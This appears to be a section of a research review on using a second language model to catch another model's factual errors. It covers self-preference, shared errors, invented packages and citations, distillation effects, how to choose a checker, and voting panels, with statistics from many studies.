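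A better experiment would vary the answer and the wording separately. Researchers would take questions that a checker gets wrong and show it two wrong answers, its own and another equally plausible one. Each would appear once in the checker's wording and once in another model's, and the researchers would record the probability the checker assigns to each text. If style is the cause, the acceptance rate should depend on whose wording is used. If familiarity is the cause, the rate should depend on the text's probability, whoever wrote it. If the cause is that the checker lacks the fact, it should accept its own wrong answer more often than the other one in either wording. Repeating the test on questions that the checker answers correctly would show how much knowing the right answer reduces its acceptance of wrong ones.

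### How far the results apply to recalled facts

The image results are a poor guide to how large the effect is for recalled facts, because a model may know what a collapsed lung looks like and still misread the scan. False acceptance rates also vary widely among image questions. In a side comparison, Jin and colleagues found that they were 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones.

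Results on reasoning tasks may not carry over to factual claims. A model may notice an arithmetic slip on a second pass because it can repeat the steps, but it can't check a wrong birthplace that way. Phalod suggests that this difference may explain why models audited their own answers more reliably on science questions than on common misconceptions. A model may notice that its reasoning is weak but miss that a fluent answer is false. Phalod presents this as an interpretation, not a demonstrated cause, and the two question sets also differ in other ways.

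The closest evidence on factual questions comes from Roytburg and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, also the source of those misconception questions. Three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters favoured their own less truthful answers 9 to 12 points more than they favoured other models' less truthful answers to the same questions. A panel of other language models judged which answers were more truthful, so some of those labels may be wrong.

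Style can affect judgements more when answers are longer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model on a panel ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than the rest of the panel did. But the results depended heavily on the measure. One model, Terra, ranked its own answers above 93.7% of competing ones, yet had the most negative bias of any model when the researchers compared scores instead of ranks. The models were judging overall quality, so a model could favour its own answer for its tone or organisation without accepting a false statement in it.

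## Which factual errors do models share, and is common training data the cause?

Even a checker that doesn't favour its own errors will accept a false claim if it has learned the same falsehood as the generator. It's hard to tell how often this happens, because two results seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. But Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time on one leaderboard and 60% on another.

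### How both results can be true

The two results measure different things. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) separate how often both models are wrong when at least one is from how often they give the same answer when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues' percentages cover only the second, whereas the 9.6% also depends on how often Llama was wrong and on whether it repeated its answer every time.

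In an invented example, Qwen makes 100 self-consistent errors, and Llama also gets 40 of those questions wrong. Llama gives Qwen's wrong answer at least once on 20 of the 40, but gives it all 16 times on only 10. The models therefore match on 50% of the questions they both miss, while Tan and colleagues' method would count an overlap of 10%, or 10 of Qwen's 100 errors. The counting method could explain the whole gap, although the real numbers may divide differently.

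Question format also affects how often models share errors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same 150 news questions with and without five answer options. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and about 70% to 71% without, so removing them more than doubled the errors. With more errors, two models have more chances to be wrong together, as in Chen's test, where the all-wrong rate rose without options. But open questions also allow a wider range of wrong answers, so the models may make different errors. The news study measured only accuracy, so we can't tell from it which effect is larger.

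Ding found a related pattern within single models. On competition mathematics, where the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, a model's consistency correlated with correctness at 0.31 to 0.59. On four-option science questions, the correlation was 0.20 to 0.38. The subjects differ as well as the formats, but repeated agreement should be stronger evidence of a correct answer when there are a thousand possible answers.

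Models sometimes give the same answer even to open-ended questions. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 models to name things such as a tree or a colour. For the tree, 94% named an oak when limited to one word, and 95% did in free replies. Painters were an exception, because the most common answer changed from Picasso in one-word replies to Vincent van Gogh in free ones. None of these answers is an error, but models that don't know a fact may fall back on popular answers in the same way.

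The result depends heavily on which models are compared. Kim and colleagues' data include two Llama models that gave the same answer to 97% of the questions they both missed; one is apparently a version of the other that can also read images. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) found that the most similar pair of models gave different answers to 16% of MMLU-Pro questions, while other pairs differed on 76%. Even models of similar accuracy often disagreed. After removing the effect of letter preferences on guesses, Ali found a small excess of shared errors and traced much of it to two pairs of near-duplicate models and one very small model. Tan and colleagues compared two models of different sizes from different developers, which probably lowered the overlap.

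To measure how much each of these three causes contributes to the gap, researchers would have to give the same pairs of models the same questions in both formats and count the identical errors in each. Until then, asking which kinds of errors models share is more useful.

### Popular misconceptions

Misconceptions are the most obvious candidates for shared errors, because so many people write them down. *DISCO* (2025) gives an example from the misconception test TruthfulQA, which asks which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answer "Gillette", although no razor is objectively best. The paper suggests that they learned this from advertising slogans, which is plausible but is a guess about the training data.

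Tieman and Markou tested 38 models on TruthfulQA and nine other benchmarks. They also had the models answer 100 unrelated, open-ended prompts and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together, since answers that share more structure compress better. Pairs whose answers shared less structure gave the same wrong answer somewhat less often, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The correlation between this difference in structure and shared errors averaged only −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

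Tieman and Markou's analysis shows that some pairs share more errors than others, but it isn't designed to find misconceptions that nearly all models share. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match, and counted only the agreement above that estimate. If almost every model wrongly answered "Gillette", two models that gave that answer would show no excess agreement, even though checking one against the other would not reveal the error.

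A second model that has learned the same misconception will probably repeat or accept it. But well-known misconceptions often have well-known corrections, so a model that has learned the correction could detect the error and supply the right answer. For this kind of error, how well the checker handles misconceptions seems to matter more than whether it comes from another company. This is an inference, since neither study tested whether one model can catch another's misconceptions.

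### Rare and outdated facts

If neither model knows an obscure date, each has to guess. The guesses will usually differ, which shows that at least one is wrong but not which date is right. Some evidence suggests that models guess more on subjects with less written about them. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for academic references and looked them up in three databases. About 50% of the references in structural engineering had no confirmed match, compared with 27% in language processing and AI. Naser attributes the difference to how much text on each field the models saw, which the study didn't measure.

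Models' guesses about rare facts can also match. Two wrong guesses always match on yes-or-no questions, such as those about writing systems in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*. They could also match on an open question that has an obvious guess. For example, two models might both say London when asked where an obscure Victorian engineer was born. A second model should therefore be best at detecting errors about rare facts when there are many possible answers and none is an obvious guess.

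Outdated facts are different, because the models have learned an answer that used to be right. If a company replaced its chief executive after both models' training data ended, both will probably name the old one, consistently and confidently. A checker with newer training data could correct the claim, although Davidson and colleagues' retrained models still accepted old answers after learning new ones. An older checker can make things worse, because it may reject a newer model's correct answer.

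There is little evidence that models share outdated facts. Naser found that all ten models produced more unconfirmed references when asked for recent work than for foundational work, with averages of 74% and 55%. But a model that invents a recent paper is missing a fact, not repeating an outdated one. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) provides a closer case in its study of the software packages that models suggest to programmers. Fourteen of the suggested JavaScript names belonged to packages that had existed but disappeared before the test. The models may have remembered these names or made them up independently.

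### Invented packages and citations

Package names are useful for studying whether models make up the same things, because an official registry lists the packages that exist. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026) gave six models 2,794 programming tasks in Rust, a language whose packages are called crates. About 22% of the models' references to crates didn't match any crate on the researchers' list of real ones.

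These errors fell into two groups. In the first, models treated part of Rust's standard library, such as its "thread" module, as a separate package. The second contained all other names with no matching package. In the first group, 55% of the names came from more than one model, compared with 25% in the second.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the models in pairs, dividing the number of names both produced by the number at least one produced. This ratio averaged 0.44 for misused library names and 0.16 for the rest. For two lists of equal length, that means about 61% and 28% of the names on each list also appear on the other. Models were therefore much more likely to share a confusion about a real name than an outright invention.

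The first figure may be too high. Half of the ten most frequent names look like real Rust names with a stray "t" in front, such as "trefcell" for RefCell and "thashset" for HashSet. If the software that extracted the names added the letter, the models didn't share those mistakes. Churilov corrected a similar problem after 26 names on an earlier list of universal inventions turned out to come from correct code.

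Churilov's revised results cover about 40,000 Python and JavaScript tasks for each of five models from 2025 and 2026. The average overlap between two models' invented package names was 0.22, close to the figure for Rust's outright inventions. Every one of the five models produced the same 104 of the 2,282 invented names, or 4.6%. But those 104 names accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. A programmer who comes across an invented package therefore has a fair chance of seeing one that all five models produced.

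A name counted as universal if every model used it somewhere in the 40,000 tasks, not necessarily in the same task, so a second model wouldn't necessarily repeat the error 42% of the time. Asking a second model to do the same task could still expose many of the errors. A registry lookup is a better check, but it can fail if someone has registered the invented name. People registered 25 of the 2,282 names within about six months, at least one of them with malware.

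Models seem to share invented citations less often. In Naser's study, 16.5% of the titles that a single model cited matched a real publication, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. The remaining 12.6% and 4.4% probably overstate the number of shared inventions, because the strict matching rule missed some real papers. In a sample of 75 near matches that had been counted as invented, 71 were real.

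Agreement between models is therefore good evidence that a reference exists, but asking one model several times may be enough. When one model gave the same title in at least two of three attempts, 88.9% of the titles matched, about the same as when two models agreed. Invented citations mostly vary from one attempt to the next, so asking again catches many of them. Repeating the question would also reject real papers that the model gave only once, and comparing models would reject those that only one model gave.

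A second model may accept an invention that it wouldn't have produced itself. *Shared Imagination* (2024) had models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts, then had 13 models answer them. They chose the intended answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. The models are now old, and the wording of the questions may have given the answer away. Still, the result is a reason to ask a second model for its own references instead of asking it whether the first model's look right.

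### Hard questions as an alternative cause

It is tempting to conclude that models share errors because they learned from the same text. But models could be wrong on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested this on the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. They borrowed a formula from educational testing:

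probability of a right answer = Φ(aᵢ·θⱼ + dᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the ability of model j, dᵢ is how easy item i is, and aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item. The function Φ turns the sum into a probability. Each answer option counts as an item, so the formula can account for wrong options that most models tend to choose. Jo and colleagues subtracted the predicted probabilities from the actual results and measured how much the differences still rose and fell together.

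Question difficulty explains part of the overlap in models' errors, but not all of it. On HELM, adjusting for difficulty removed much of the apparent correlation and made some of it slightly negative. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, groups of similar models remained after the adjustment. Differences between subjects such as mathematics and reading didn't explain these groups, which seemed to reflect who had made the models and how.

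The HELM result is less reassuring than it looks because it judges a question's difficulty only by how many models got it wrong. If every model had learned the same false date, the formula would treat the question as difficult and find no unusual overlap. Jo and colleagues saw this problem with OpenAI's models, which seemed almost unrelated until the researchers added models from other companies to the analysis. They also prove that a flexible enough account of difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement. This kind of analysis needs an independent measure of difficulty, such as how often people get each question wrong, to distinguish shared errors from hard questions.

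### Similar later training

Different companies also use similar methods in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* lists similar post-training, shared text and similar architecture among the possible reasons why forecasting errors are correlated, but doesn't test any of them.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on two copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained to act as judges, using the same procedure but different random seeds, which change the chance elements of training. The correlation between the two judges' errors was 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

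The correlation between the two copies, whose training was nearly identical, was only 0.12 to 0.15 higher than between different models. The copies shared both their starting point and their later training, so either could explain the difference. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to give one base model several kinds of later training, and give several base models the same kind. The models were also judging other answers, so the numbers may not apply to recalled facts.

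### Learning from another model's answers

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This practice, called distillation, is an obvious way for false claims to pass from one model to another. In *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025), a language model checked 40 answers that an older Google model had written as training material and found clear factual errors in 11, including invented minimum scores and statistics. The sample is small and the checker could have been wrong, but a student could easily be trained on false claims this way.

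Whether a student model learns its teacher's errors depends on the training method. *ErrOPD* (2026) taught a teacher model to stop some lists after the seventh item, an error it then made in 2.25% of samples. Some students were trained with forward KL, which penalizes a student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write. These students made the error in about 1.5% of samples. Others were trained with reverse KL, which mainly penalizes a student for writing things the teacher would be unlikely to write. None of their 6,400 samples contained the error.

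This experiment is evidence of cause because the researchers planted the error and could trace it. But the error was cutting a list short, not stating a false fact, and the experiment can't show how much of the overlap between commercial models comes from distillation.

A student model can also pick up a tendency from its teacher without copying particular errors. In *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), some students began to invent facts when answering questions they had got right before distillation. The paper attributes this to overconfidence passed on by the teacher. Two models could then be equally prone to inventing facts but invent different ones, and comparing their answers would often expose these errors.

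A student model trained by distillation shares only some of its teacher's failures. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compared two students with their teacher, the Chinese model Kimi K3, on 5,000 chemical reactions. The larger student failed on 34% of the reactions that the teacher got wrong, compared with 20% of all the reactions. For the smaller student, the figures were 64% and 57%. Both students' errors overlapped with the teacher's more than chance would predict, but the larger student still solved about two thirds of the reactions that the teacher got wrong. These counts record only whether an answer was right, so the models may have given different wrong answers even where both failed.

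### Shared training text

The best way to test whether shared text causes shared errors is to change the text and nothing else. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) did something close to this with small language models that classify text. Models with different initial training data were about equally accurate, but their errors differed more than those of models with the same initial data. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found a similar effect in systems that make decisions about people. Sharing training data reliably made the systems fail the same individuals, while sharing a base model had mixed effects.

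Training on the same data doesn't make models identical. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) trained copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same text with different random seeds. On most tasks, the copies agreed on more than 90% of ordinary test items. On unusual items where a common shortcut fails, agreement was 88% between copies with the same initial training and 82% between those with different seeds. These percentages include right answers, so the overlap in errors must have been lower.

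Together, these experiments make it likely that shared training text is one cause of shared errors. They don't show how large a cause it is for current models, which are far bigger and write answers instead of choosing categories. Churilov's results on invented package names are a reason not to assume that it is the main cause. Two Claude models, from the same company, had an overlap of only 0.18, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overlap of any pair, at 0.34. Churilov can't tell whether that pair learned from the same sources or formed names by similar rules. A rule such as adding a familiar ending to a package name could lead two models to invent the same name even if it was in neither model's training data.

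Researchers already have many of the models they would need for a better test. *DataDecide* (2025) describes models trained on 25 different bodies of text, in 14 sizes of up to a billion parameters, to find out which text produces the most accurate models. Researchers could also ask these models factual questions and count the identical wrong answers each pair gives. If shared text contributes to shared errors, pairs trained on the same text should give more identical wrong answers than equally accurate pairs trained on different text.

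Even this comparison might understate the effect, because several of the 25 collections draw on the same web pages. A stricter experiment would plant a false date in the training text of only some models. If only the models trained on it repeated the false date, question difficulty couldn't explain the shared error. Varying the number of documents with the false date and the number with the correct one would show how common a falsehood has to be before two models both learn it.

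## Does a second model help by being different or by being more accurate?

A checker from another company has often learned different things than the generator and is also better at the task. If it catches errors that a self-check misses, either difference could be the reason. A cheap model from another company should be enough if having learned different things matters more, but if accuracy matters more, the best available model should do the checking, even when it is also the generator.

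Much of the evidence for cross-checks doesn't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a more accurate one. In the main comparison by Gorbett and Jana, every checker was over five percentage points more accurate than its generator. Tan and colleagues found that a larger checker helped more than one from a different model family.

### A strong checker that also does well on its own answers

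*PROVE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checks and cross-checks on 8,048 answers that four commercial and open models gave to questions about medical images. The checker answers several further questions, such as ones that reword the original question, offer a similar wrong answer as an alternative, or ask for a description of the image without mentioning the answer. A formula fitted to labelled examples combines the results into a risk score.

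The AUROC was 0.821 with GPT-5.4 as the checker and 0.726 when each model checked its own answers. The advantage of cross-checking is less clear when the results are split by model.

| Model that gave the answers | AUROC when it checked itself | AUROC when GPT-5.4 checked it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.801 | 0.801 (the same check) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.648 | 0.844 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.645 | 0.799 |
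| Qwen3-VL-235B | 0.642 | 0.836 |

GPT-5.4 checked its own answers about as well as it checked Gemini's, and far better than the other three models checked their own. A quarter of the checks in the cross-check figure of 0.821 are GPT-5.4's checks of itself.

Zhou, Li and colleagues also had each model check all the answers. Gemini scored 0.735, Qwen 0.712 and Claude 0.689, so a different model helped much less when it wasn't GPT-5.4. They report that cross-checks beat self-checks for every model, but also that GPT-5.4 was the best checker of every model's answers. These two claims contradict each other for GPT-5.4's own answers, since the second implies that its self-check was the best.

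A second model may still help partly by being different. Gemini, Qwen and Claude all scored lower when checking their own answers than when checking the full set. But telling a weak model's answers from a strong model's also raises the full-set score. The four self-checks, for example, average 0.684 when scored separately, compared with 0.726 when pooled.

The results also depended on the checking method. With a simpler check that compares an answer with further samples, GPT-5.4 scored 0.662 as the checker, compared with 0.650 for the self-checks. Claude and Qwen checked their own answers better than GPT-5.4 did.

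### Varying accuracy and family separately

Gorbett and Jana tested whether cross-model perplexity worked better when the checker was much more accurate than the generator. On MMLU, the accuracy gap made almost no difference (a correlation of 0.12), and the best results came from models of similar size but different families. On trivia questions, the correlation was 0.63, and pairs with a large gap had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small one. They conclude that a different model of the same size is enough for multiple-choice questions, but that open-ended questions need a more accurate checker.

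The trivia result makes sense, because a checker can't recognise a wrong singer if it has never learned who sang the song. The MMLU result is harder to interpret, because models of similar size aren't always similarly accurate. In one of the best pairs, Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B with an AUROC of 0.90, but Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo only 56%. Gorbett and Jana also didn't test any checker that was less accurate than its generator.

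Song did test a weaker checker. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Claude reviewed them in a fresh session, as did three models from other companies. Of the planted factual errors, Claude found 48%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 35%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and GPT-5.4 58%. Of the three outside models, only the strongest, GPT-5.4, found more factual errors than Claude did. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

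One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors of all kinds, while two Claude reviews found 64. But the mixed pair wasn't clearly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. On the 29 pieces where that comparison was possible, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. Adding GPT-5.4 could have helped because it was different from Claude or because it was better at reviewing. The size of the gain is also uncertain because Claude's results varied between its three rounds of reviews, which found 56, 37 and 29 errors.

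Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, varied model size and family separately. Each model read the same evidence on 300 real-world claims and classified it as supporting, refuting, conflicting or insufficient. Qwen 3.5 9B was right on 186 claims, Qwen 3.5 27B on 156, and Google's Gemma 4 31B on 157. The larger models scored lower mainly because they called the evidence insufficient more often. A bigger model isn't always a more accurate checker, though the researchers had developed the prompt on the 9B model, which may have favoured it.

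Pavlíček and colleagues also found that two models from different families had more overlap in the claims they got wrong than two models from the same family. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from the models' accuracy alone and 1 is complete overlap, Qwen 27B and Gemma scored 0.78, while the two Qwen models scored 0.52. Qwen 27B and Gemma gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both missed. Much of this overlap probably comes from both models tending not to give a definite verdict, rather than from the same factual errors.

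Pavlíček and colleagues then used the models in a longer procedure. Qwen 27B proposed quotations from the evidence, a checker judged what each one established, and a fixed rule turned those judgements into a verdict or left the case undecided. When the rule produced a verdict, it replaced Qwen 27B's own. Using the smaller Qwen as the checker gave the biggest improvement, from 156 correct verdicts to 186, but the smaller Qwen had also got 186 right on its own, in less than a fifth of the time.

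### Pairs of models judging the same claims

Gorbett and colleagues measured accuracy and error correlation in the same experiment. They used 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which included simple statements of fact, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage and the sentiment of film reviews. The researchers compared the models in pairs, which gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset.

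Most of the results come from linear probes, which classify a claim as true or false using a model's hidden states instead of its reply. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products and classifies the claim as true if the total passes a cut-off. Researchers set the weights using claims they know to be true or false. The mass-mean probe takes its weights from the difference between the average hidden state for true claims and the average for false ones. The logistic probe uses logistic regression, a standard way to find the weights that best predict a yes-or-no label.

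| Probe | Families | Error correlation | False claims that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different | 0.35 | 8.9% |

With both probes, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors. But the rate of shared false acceptance changed by less than one percentage point, and with the logistic probe it went up. The rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

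The formula for shared false acceptance explains why. Suppose two checkers each accept 21% of false claims, about the average for the mass-mean probes. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4.4% of the time. A correlation of 0.36 adds 6.0 points, for a total of 10.4%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces the addition to 4.3 points but does not change the 4.4%, so the total falls only to 8.7%.

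A more accurate checker can help as much as one from a different family. If the correlation stays at 0.36 but one checker accepts 15% of false claims instead of 21%, the share of false claims that both accept is 8.4%. A less accurate checker can also cancel the benefit of a different family. If the correlation is 0.26 but one checker accepts 27% of false claims, that share returns to 10.4%.

Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those two models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, shared false acceptance with the logistic probe was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs. With the mass-mean probe, it was still higher for same-family pairs (9.8%) than for cross-family pairs (8.9%), but that difference disappeared among models of similar size.

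Choosing the pair of checkers with the least correlated errors could let more false claims through. On the simple factual statements, that pair jointly accepted 4.9% of the false claims, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. On questions about a passage, the figures were 12.8% and 6.3%. The least correlated pairs contained weaker checkers, so their errors overlapped more by chance.

Gorbett and colleagues also compared the mass-mean probes with the models' direct answers, after adjusting the answers' cut-offs so that both methods called the same share of claims true. Shared false acceptance was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy. The part expected by chance fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

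Correlation between the checkers' errors still matters. It accounted for roughly half of the shared false acceptance among the probe pairs, so independent errors would have helped a lot, but using a model from a different family didn't provide them. Correlation also matters proportionally more when both checkers are accurate.

### A minimum that needs no labels

Measuring shared false acceptance normally requires people to label claims as true or false. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to calculate a lower bound without labels, by pairing each claim with its opposite so that exactly one is true. In one of their pairs, the first statement is that 61 is less than 72 and the second is that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one, whichever one that is. The lower bound is the share of pairs on which this happens.

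In their example, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In six of those 10, both models also accept the true statement. The rate of shared false acceptance is 10%, and the lower bound on it is 6%. In the other four, at least one model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, which someone who doesn't know which statement is true can't distinguish from a correct verdict.

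The bound therefore misses errors that a model makes consistently. If two models have both learned that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, both will accept that claim and reject its opposite, and the bound will be zero. No analysis of the same verdicts can fix this without extra assumptions, because Gorbett and colleagues prove that those verdicts could come from two models that are both right or two that are both wrong.

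The proportion of shared false acceptances that the bound accounts for depends heavily on how the models answer. For direct answers, it ranged from 71% to 98% across datasets, but it was this high partly because the models said yes too often. With the adjusted cut-offs, it ranged from 30% to 78%. Although a high bound is a good reason to reject a pair of checkers, a low one isn't a good reason to trust them.

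### What the fixed claims leave out

The models in this study judged claims from datasets, not their own answers, so the own-error effect couldn't appear. The study also didn't include self-checks, since even its same-family pairs were two different models, such as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. It therefore tests whether the second model should come from another family, not whether to use a second model at all.

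This removes much of the apparent conflict with the evidence for cross-checks. Jin and colleagues found that models accepted their own errors more readily than other models' errors, even after allowing for how convincing each model's errors were. Using any other model as the checker, even one from the same family, could avoid that problem. A checker from a different family might then have little advantage beyond its accuracy.

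Lu and colleagues found that checkers from another family helped more than siblings did, which doesn't fit this explanation as well. Their models checked real answers, and Gorbett and colleagues acknowledge that errors may be more correlated in that setting. To settle this, researchers would need to test siblings and outside models on a generator's own wrong answers, using models that are equally accurate on claims from other sources.

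### Choosing a checker by measuring it

A checker's general accuracy poorly predicts how well it will catch a particular generator's errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, the probes accepted about a fifth of false claims on average. But when the more accurate probe in a pair accepted a false claim, the other also accepted it about 60% of the time.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better checkers, but their own errors were harder to catch. When some strong models wrote the answers, GPT-4o was no more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify stronger models' errors on hard mathematics problems. GPT-5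 caught a smaller share of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors than of its own, so a different model's errors aren't always easier to spot.

The safest way to choose a checker is to test the candidates on the generator's claims. People label a random sample of those claims as true or false, and each candidate judges the same sample without seeing the labels. The generator should be one of the candidates. The sample shouldn't be limited to claims that some checker has flagged, because that would leave out the errors that every candidate accepts.

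The sample gives each checker's false acceptance and false rejection rates for this generator. Choi and colleagues recommend looking at the gap between a checker's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers. The gap is 50 points for a checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and zero for a checker that accepts everything.

A small sample can rule out a bad checker but may not show which of two good ones is better. If a fifth of the generator's claims are false, labelling 250 claims should yield about 50 false ones. A checker that accepts 20 of those 50 has a measured false acceptance rate of 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 28% to 54%. The estimate of the false rejection rate is more precise because it is based on about 200 true claims. If the checker rejects 20 of them, the plausible range is about 7% to 15%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge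 Evaluations* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting results without such ranges, and *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same two rates to adjust the pass mark for a model graded by an imperfect checker.

Comparing two checkers on the same false claims makes better use of the labels. Suppose a second checker accepts only 12 of the 50, catching 11 errors that the first misses but missing three that the first catches. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 6% of the time, so it would be worth labelling more claims before paying extra for the second checker. Running both checkers on thousands of unlabelled claims wouldn't help, because without labels we can't tell which verdicts are wrong.

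The measurements apply to only one generator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends testing how well a checker judges each model before using one labelled set for several models. An upgraded generator also needs a new labelled sample, because its remaining errors may be the ones the old checker is worst at catching.

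## Do mixed panels and debates add to a single second check?

Finding the best checker requires labelled claims, which many users don't have. They could instead ask several models and combine the results, so that no single model's mistakes decide the outcome. This costs more than a single second check, and it catches more errors only if the extra models are often right when the others are wrong and the method of combining results then selects the right answer.

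### Votes, panels and debates

In a vote, several models answer the same question and the most common answer wins. If one model gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War and two others give 1941, the result is 1941. A vote can also use several answers from a single model.

In a judging panel, each judge accepts or rejects a claim, and a fixed rule turns the verdicts into a decision. The rule matters a great deal. In an invented example, three judges each accept 30% of false claims and reject 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent.

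| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| One checker decides | 30% | 10% |
| Accept if at least two of three accept | 21.6% | 2.8% |
| Accept only if all three accept | 2.7% | 27.1% |

Accepting a claim when most of the three checkers approve it blocks more false claims and rejects fewer true ones than a single checker does. Requiring all three to approve blocks nearly all false claims but also rejects more than a quarter of the true ones. If the three checkers always made the same mistakes, any of these voting rules would give the same results as a single checker.

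*SciLENS* (2026) uses four models, drawn at random from a pool of twenty, to screen questions for training a research system. Each model looks for evidence that the proposed answer is correct and is the only possible one. A question is kept only if all four agree on both points. This strict rule makes sense here because losing a question does little harm, but false rejections may matter more to a user who needs an answer.

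In a debate, the models read one another's answers. In the standard version, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, each model first answers alone, then sees the others' answers in later rounds and keeps or changes its own. The final answers go to a vote. Du and colleagues used copies of one model and reported gains on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies. ReConcile, which Justin Chen, Saha and Bansal published later that year, used different models in what they called a round-table conference. This was appealing because models with different knowledge could correct one another, while copies of one model can do so only when their answers happen to vary.

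### How many votes a panel really has

Nine judges that share most of their mistakes provide much less information than nine independent ones. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much less:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average error correlation between pairs of them. If each vote has variance v, the average of k votes has variance v·(1 + (k − 1)·r)/k, and the average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the formula n = k/(1 + (k − 1)·r). If r is 0, the votes count as k independent votes, and if r is 1, they count as one.

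| Judges | Effective votes, r = 0.21 | r = 0.39 | r = 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 4.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |

The last row is 1/r, the most votes that any number of judges can be worth if the correlation stays the same. At a correlation of 0.39, a second judge adds about 0.4 of a vote, and going from five judges to ten adds only about 0.3.

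That correlation comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

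The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 pairs, and the best judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a user would have to know which judge is best, and Kohli identified it using the correct answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on the first task, so a user who picked one at random would, on average, have done worse than the panel.

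Even when all nine judges gave the same verdict, they were wrong on 29 of 319 pairs (9%). On another 22 pairs, all nine were wrong but didn't all give the same wrong verdict. Some of these errors may be defensible readings, because the sample deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* applies the same formula to a different task, choosing the better of two responses. Its ten judges were five small open models, each used with two different prompts. Their average error correlation was 0.21, which gives about 3.5 effective votes.

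The number of effective votes doesn't measure how accurate the judges are. The study also tested a panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three counted as only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority verdict was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs. The ten small judges had 3.75 effective votes on those pairs and were right on 60.3%, with ties counted as wrong.

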